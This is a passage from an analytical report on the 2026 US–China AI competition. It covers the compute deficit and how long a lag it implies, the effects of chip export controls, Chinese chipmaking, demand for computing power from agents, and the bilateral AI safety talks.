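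6^t = 8, so t = log 8 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.16 years, or about 14 months

The same formula gives the lag for other deficits:

| Compute deficit | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3 months |
| 2.8 times | 7 months |
| 5 times | 11 months |
| 8 times | 14 months |
| 14 times | 18 months |

A three-month lag therefore matches a deficit of only 1.6 times. The rate of improvement is uncertain, but an eightfold deficit would still mean a lag of 11 months if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and 23 months if it improved threefold.

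Part of the mismatch may come from the tests. The eight-to-ten-month lags on the private benchmarks correspond to computing deficits of 3.3 to 4.5 times, close to the low estimate of the American advantage. The formula also ignores growth in China's supply of chips. If the computing power available to Chinese developers doubled every year, the eightfold deficit would mean a lag of about 10 months instead of 14.

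### Why a small company can stay close

The calculation treats each country as a single developer, but no American company can use all the American chips. Much of their computing power goes to cloud customers, recommender systems and inference, and rival laboratories that repeat one another's work split the rest.

This division doesn't explain Moonshot's position, though, because Moonshot is small too. Suppose it had 50,000 H100e, almost three times as much as it was trying to rent in Europe. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, or 24 times as much. By the formula, Moonshot should have been 21 months behind.

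A better explanation is that the training run for a leading model needs only a small part of a company's chips. 机器之心 cites Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing power used to train them have usually been too high.

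A run of 10²⁶ operations is slightly smaller than the earlier example, which would cost about $150 million and take just under four months on the 8,000 Blackwell chips that Moonshot wanted. That cost is high for a start-up, but Moonshot needs far less than Anthropic's total computing power to train a model on the same scale.

The larger American advantage is in research. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities, but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and a company with 24 times as many chips can run far more of them.

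Chinese developers don't have to repeat all those experiments. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and anyone can study an open-weight model's design. Even when an American company keeps a method secret, its new model shows that a result is possible, so others know which problems are worth working on. Chinese companies also have their own ideas. 佘 reports that Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own architecture, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training) and a form of attention that needs less computation.

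Distillation can also pass on some of what American experiments have found. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro is evidence that Chinese progress does not depend entirely on distillation, because Moonshot released the model after American companies had strengthened their defences against it. That is a fair objection to the claim of complete dependence, but Moonshot could have collected useful outputs earlier, or from companies with weaker defences.

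Pre-training loss could help separate these explanations. It measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, so it would largely exclude the benefits of distilled examples added later. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to one that OpenAI had released in November. If Chinese developers measured their models on the same text, the results would show how far behind they are in pre-training alone. That lag may be longer than the overall one, since ByteDance's Zhu Wenjia says the leading American laboratories have several times as much training data as Chinese companies.

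## What the chip controls have changed in the US–China race

Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of American ones despite having far less computing power. Supporters of chip controls think Chinese developers would have caught up completely without the controls, while critics point out that four years of controls haven't opened a wide gap. Which side is right depends on what would have happened if the United States had never restricted chips. Researchers can only estimate that, and they have better evidence for some effects than for others.

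### The case for and against the controls

Supporters of tight controls believe computing power decides who leads. The Biden administration assumed that artificial general intelligence was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China achieved it first, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). On that assumption, even a small lead justifies losing a lot of trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose concern is more immediate, calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

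These supporters also say the earlier rules let some chips through. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent confronted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing Nvidia chips. Lutnick's department oversees chip exports, but Bessent's led the work on the November rule.

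Nvidia, under Jensen Huang, argued for selling chips to China. It said that if it left, its customers there would buy Huawei's chips and help Huawei fix its software. Developers in other countries might then start using Chinese chips too, which would reduce Washington's influence over them. American companies also told Washington that the controls reduce the revenue they need to stay ahead, JPMorganChase notes.

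Beijing considers dependence on American chips a greater danger than a temporary shortage, and its latest five-year plan prioritizes self-reliance in chips and computing power. Many Chinese executives would still buy Nvidia's chips if they could, but they now plan for a future without them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects all Chinese companies to "have to rely on domestic supply chains and domestic chips" (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

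Others think controls can only buy time. JPMorganChase describes the American lead as real but fragile. In May 2026, it expected China to develop a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders in April, and Moonshot released the weights of the similarly capable Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Defenders therefore had at most seven months to repair their systems before anyone could download a comparable model. That is long enough to fix a lot of software, but probably not to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations.

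President Trump told reporters before the Shenzhen summit that he understood both sides but feared new restrictions could cause a "blow-up with China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. US dependence on China for critical minerals also makes Washington more cautious. After the summit, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports. The administration therefore seems unlikely to tighten chip controls again soon.

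### China's share of computing power

China's share of the AI chips that companies own fell between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This is the best evidence that the controls worked, but the ownership share leaves out rented and smuggled chips. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia because it can't buy them lowers China's share of ownership without losing any computing power. With rented and smuggled chips included, China had about 14% of the world total, but there is no comparable figure for earlier years.

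China's computing power has kept growing despite the controls. The official total nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, although some of the increase probably came from chips that had arrived earlier.

Even without controls, China's share would probably have been small, because its companies spend less. J.P. Morgan Research estimates that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, according to JPMorganChase. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had capital expenditure of roughly $50 billion. If everyone had been able to buy the same chips at the same prices, the Chinese companies' share of the computing power would have been

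50 ÷ (490 + 50) ≈ 9%

This estimate is crude because the two sums cover different kinds of spending and leave out China's start-ups and telecom companies. Still, 9% is much closer to China's actual share than to half. China's lower spending therefore seems to explain much of the American advantage.

The controls also reduced spending by Chinese companies, as at Tencent in 2025. That makes the controls' effect harder to isolate, because nobody knows how much these companies would have spent if they could have bought Nvidia's best chips.

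### The pace of releases

Chinese model releases showed little sign of slowing before November 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro just over three months later. Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese models' average lag behind US models hardly changed between October 2025 and early 2026.

The chip controls could have had an effect even if China's lag has stayed steady, because Chinese developers might have caught up with more chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips is the clearest example of lost time.

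Chinese executives have predicted delays since the November rule. Lau called the rule "unfortunate" and said Tencent would now take longer to train its next main model. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau told analysts on November 18.

Lau was talking about training. On the same call, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the rule had no impact on the company's cloud business, because it mostly runs inference and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Lau also predicted that the controls would "speed up" China's chip industry in the long run.

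Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the rule would affect the company's products in 2027, and suggested that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45% before returning to 50% or more by 2028. Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue grew 53% in the September quarter, Ganglani reports. A year of growth at 30% to 45% would leave that revenue 5% to 15% lower than a year of growth at 53%. Wu's figures are a forecast, and growth might have slowed without the rule. He said it was too early to know how the rule would affect the Qwen models.

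The Information says Chinese developers face a "dire future" because of limits on both rented chips and distillation. ByteDance could help separate the two effects, since it rents chips abroad but says it doesn't use distillation. If its models are also late, the loss of rented chips becomes a more likely cause of the delays. The comparison is imperfect, because months before the rule ByteDance had already postponed Doubao 2.2, and soon after the rule it reorganised its Seed team.

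### Progress in Chinese chips

American controls both help and hurt Chinese chipmakers. Limits on Nvidia's finished chips bring Huawei more customers, but limits on chipmaking machines, foreign foundries and HBM make it harder for Huawei to supply those customers.

Huang's argument is mainly about finished chips. A government can, without contradiction, let China buy the H200 while denying it the means to make advanced chips. The United States has done roughly this since January 2026.

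The controls have led large Chinese companies to revise their budgets, moving money from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers, as Huang warned. Huawei will probably remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2027, according to AsiaOne. But Chinese factories already can't keep up with orders, so at first much of the extra money may just raise prices. Over several years it could pay for new production lines and better software.

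Chinese and American officials and executives disagree about how good China's chips are. Wu told investors that T-Head's current chips can fully support training even "ultra-large-scale" models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so Wu has a reason to praise them. Bessent called China's chip industry "probably many years behind", which suits an administration that wants its controls to look effective. Epoch AI's forecast of a four-year lag in 2028 is closer to Bessent's view.

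China would have tried to build its own chips even without the controls. Its 2017 AI plan, published five years before the first American chip controls, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Beijing also kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved, though Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders" from Chinese companies.

Beijing's policy was partly a response to Washington's decision in 2025 to block sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. A fair comparison would be with a China that could have bought Nvidia chips since 2022 without fearing another ban. Huawei would probably have had fewer customers in that case, but it could have bought better processors and memory from abroad.

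On balance, the controls have probably reduced the number of AI chips that Chinese companies can make so far. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so a shortage of HBM limits its output more than extra demand raises it. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese factories learn to make enough memory and advanced processors.

### Users abroad and computing power for agents

The two countries are also competing for users. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on wide adoption, through cheap, "good enough" open models and technology exports to developing countries. It finds that Chinese open models are gaining global market share, which also gives China more influence over technical standards and data.

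Chip controls do little to limit the spread of Chinese open-weight models. A bank in Brazil can download one and run it on its own servers, possibly with Nvidia chips, so the developer needs no extra chips to serve the bank.

This also means that nobody knows exactly how many people use Chinese open models, or in how many countries. Download counts include repeat downloads and miss copies people share privately. One download by a cloud company can serve customers in dozens of countries. Moonshot may know more about its largest resellers, because Kimi K3's licence requires them to sign a contract.

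A developer that runs its own service has much more trouble with the chip shortage. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, in July 2026. Within four days it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing power, according to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

AI agents will make such shortages worse. The average user of Tencent's WorkBuddy accounts for about 10 million tokens a day. If 100 million people in China used agents that heavily, and each H100e processed 18 million tokens an hour, as in the favourable Nvidia benchmark cited earlier, they would need

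(100 million × 10 million) ÷ (18 million × 24) ≈ 2.3 million H100e

That is about 70% of all the computing power that Chinese companies could use in mid-2026. Real systems are usually slower than the benchmark, although they can save work by storing results for text that an agent rereads. The five largest American owners of computing power had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025 and could run the same service on a sixth of that capacity.

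The number of AI agents a country can run may matter more than a three-month lag in their quality. A company with ten times as many chips can run more agents at once to test research ideas or look for security flaws. Better software would help Chinese companies run more agents per chip, but American companies can make many of the same improvements.

### Caution under competition

When the gap is narrow, the leader risks more by delaying. Moonshot caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 on one general index in 52 days, so Anthropic would have lost that lead if it had spent two more months on safety tests. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. A close race makes that argument more persuasive.

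American AI companies would still be under pressure to hurry if the US lead over China widened. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are often only a few points apart, and each company would worry about losing customers to the other two even if every Chinese company stopped work. China also has a reason to hurry because it is behind.

A lead can still give a developer room to be cautious. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, no Chinese developer had released anything comparable, so Anthropic risked losing fewer customers by waiting.

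Although Moonshot is behind in the race, it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Removing data is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but teaching it skills it never learned would be harder.

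The precaution had a limited effect. The new model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, which had scored only 33% on the same test. Moonshot probably lost few customers by giving up some hacking ability, and may have hoped to avoid more trouble with the US government, which had accused it of distillation and of illegally acquiring chips. If Moonshot had also sacrificed ordinary coding skill, that would be stronger evidence that a company in a close race will put safety first.

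### The talks of September and November 2026

During President Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words but used different names for the technology. Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. More seriously, neither government made clear what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. An accidental cyberattack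 by an AI agent might qualify, but the two sides could easily disagree about whether it was an accident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety.

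Bessent gave the only specific example, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) adds that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement.

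The meeting went ahead despite the chip controls. Washington had announced the rental rule three days earlier, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A deadline for a minerals deal was also approaching (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*), so China could have answered by restricting materials that American industry needs. Both governments evidently still wanted to keep talking.

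The agreement to keep a human involved in a missile launch was also easy to make, because it doesn't require anyone to train a smaller model or delay a release. Limits on training would be much harder to negotiate, and the size of the gap between the two countries could matter more in those talks.

If the United States were far ahead, it would have little reason to accept such limits, and China might see them as a way to keep it behind. If the two were close, each would have more to fear from the other's next model and more to gain from a shared limit. But an agreement would also be harder to trust, because either country could take the lead by cheating for a few months.

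Past agreements don't show which effect is stronger. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, when Chinese open models were almost ten months behind by one index. Trump and Xi reached a similar understanding two years later, when the gap was about three months. The size of the gap may matter less than what an agreement requires each side to give up.

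Any limit on training would also require each government to know roughly how many chips the other country has and who is using them. The controls have made this harder, because some Chinese companies now buy smuggled chips or rent chips through intermediaries that conceal who they are. The November rule could help a little by making data centres identify their Chinese customers. But the best public estimate of China's computing power has a range 3 million H100e wide, and a country could hide many large training runs within that margin.
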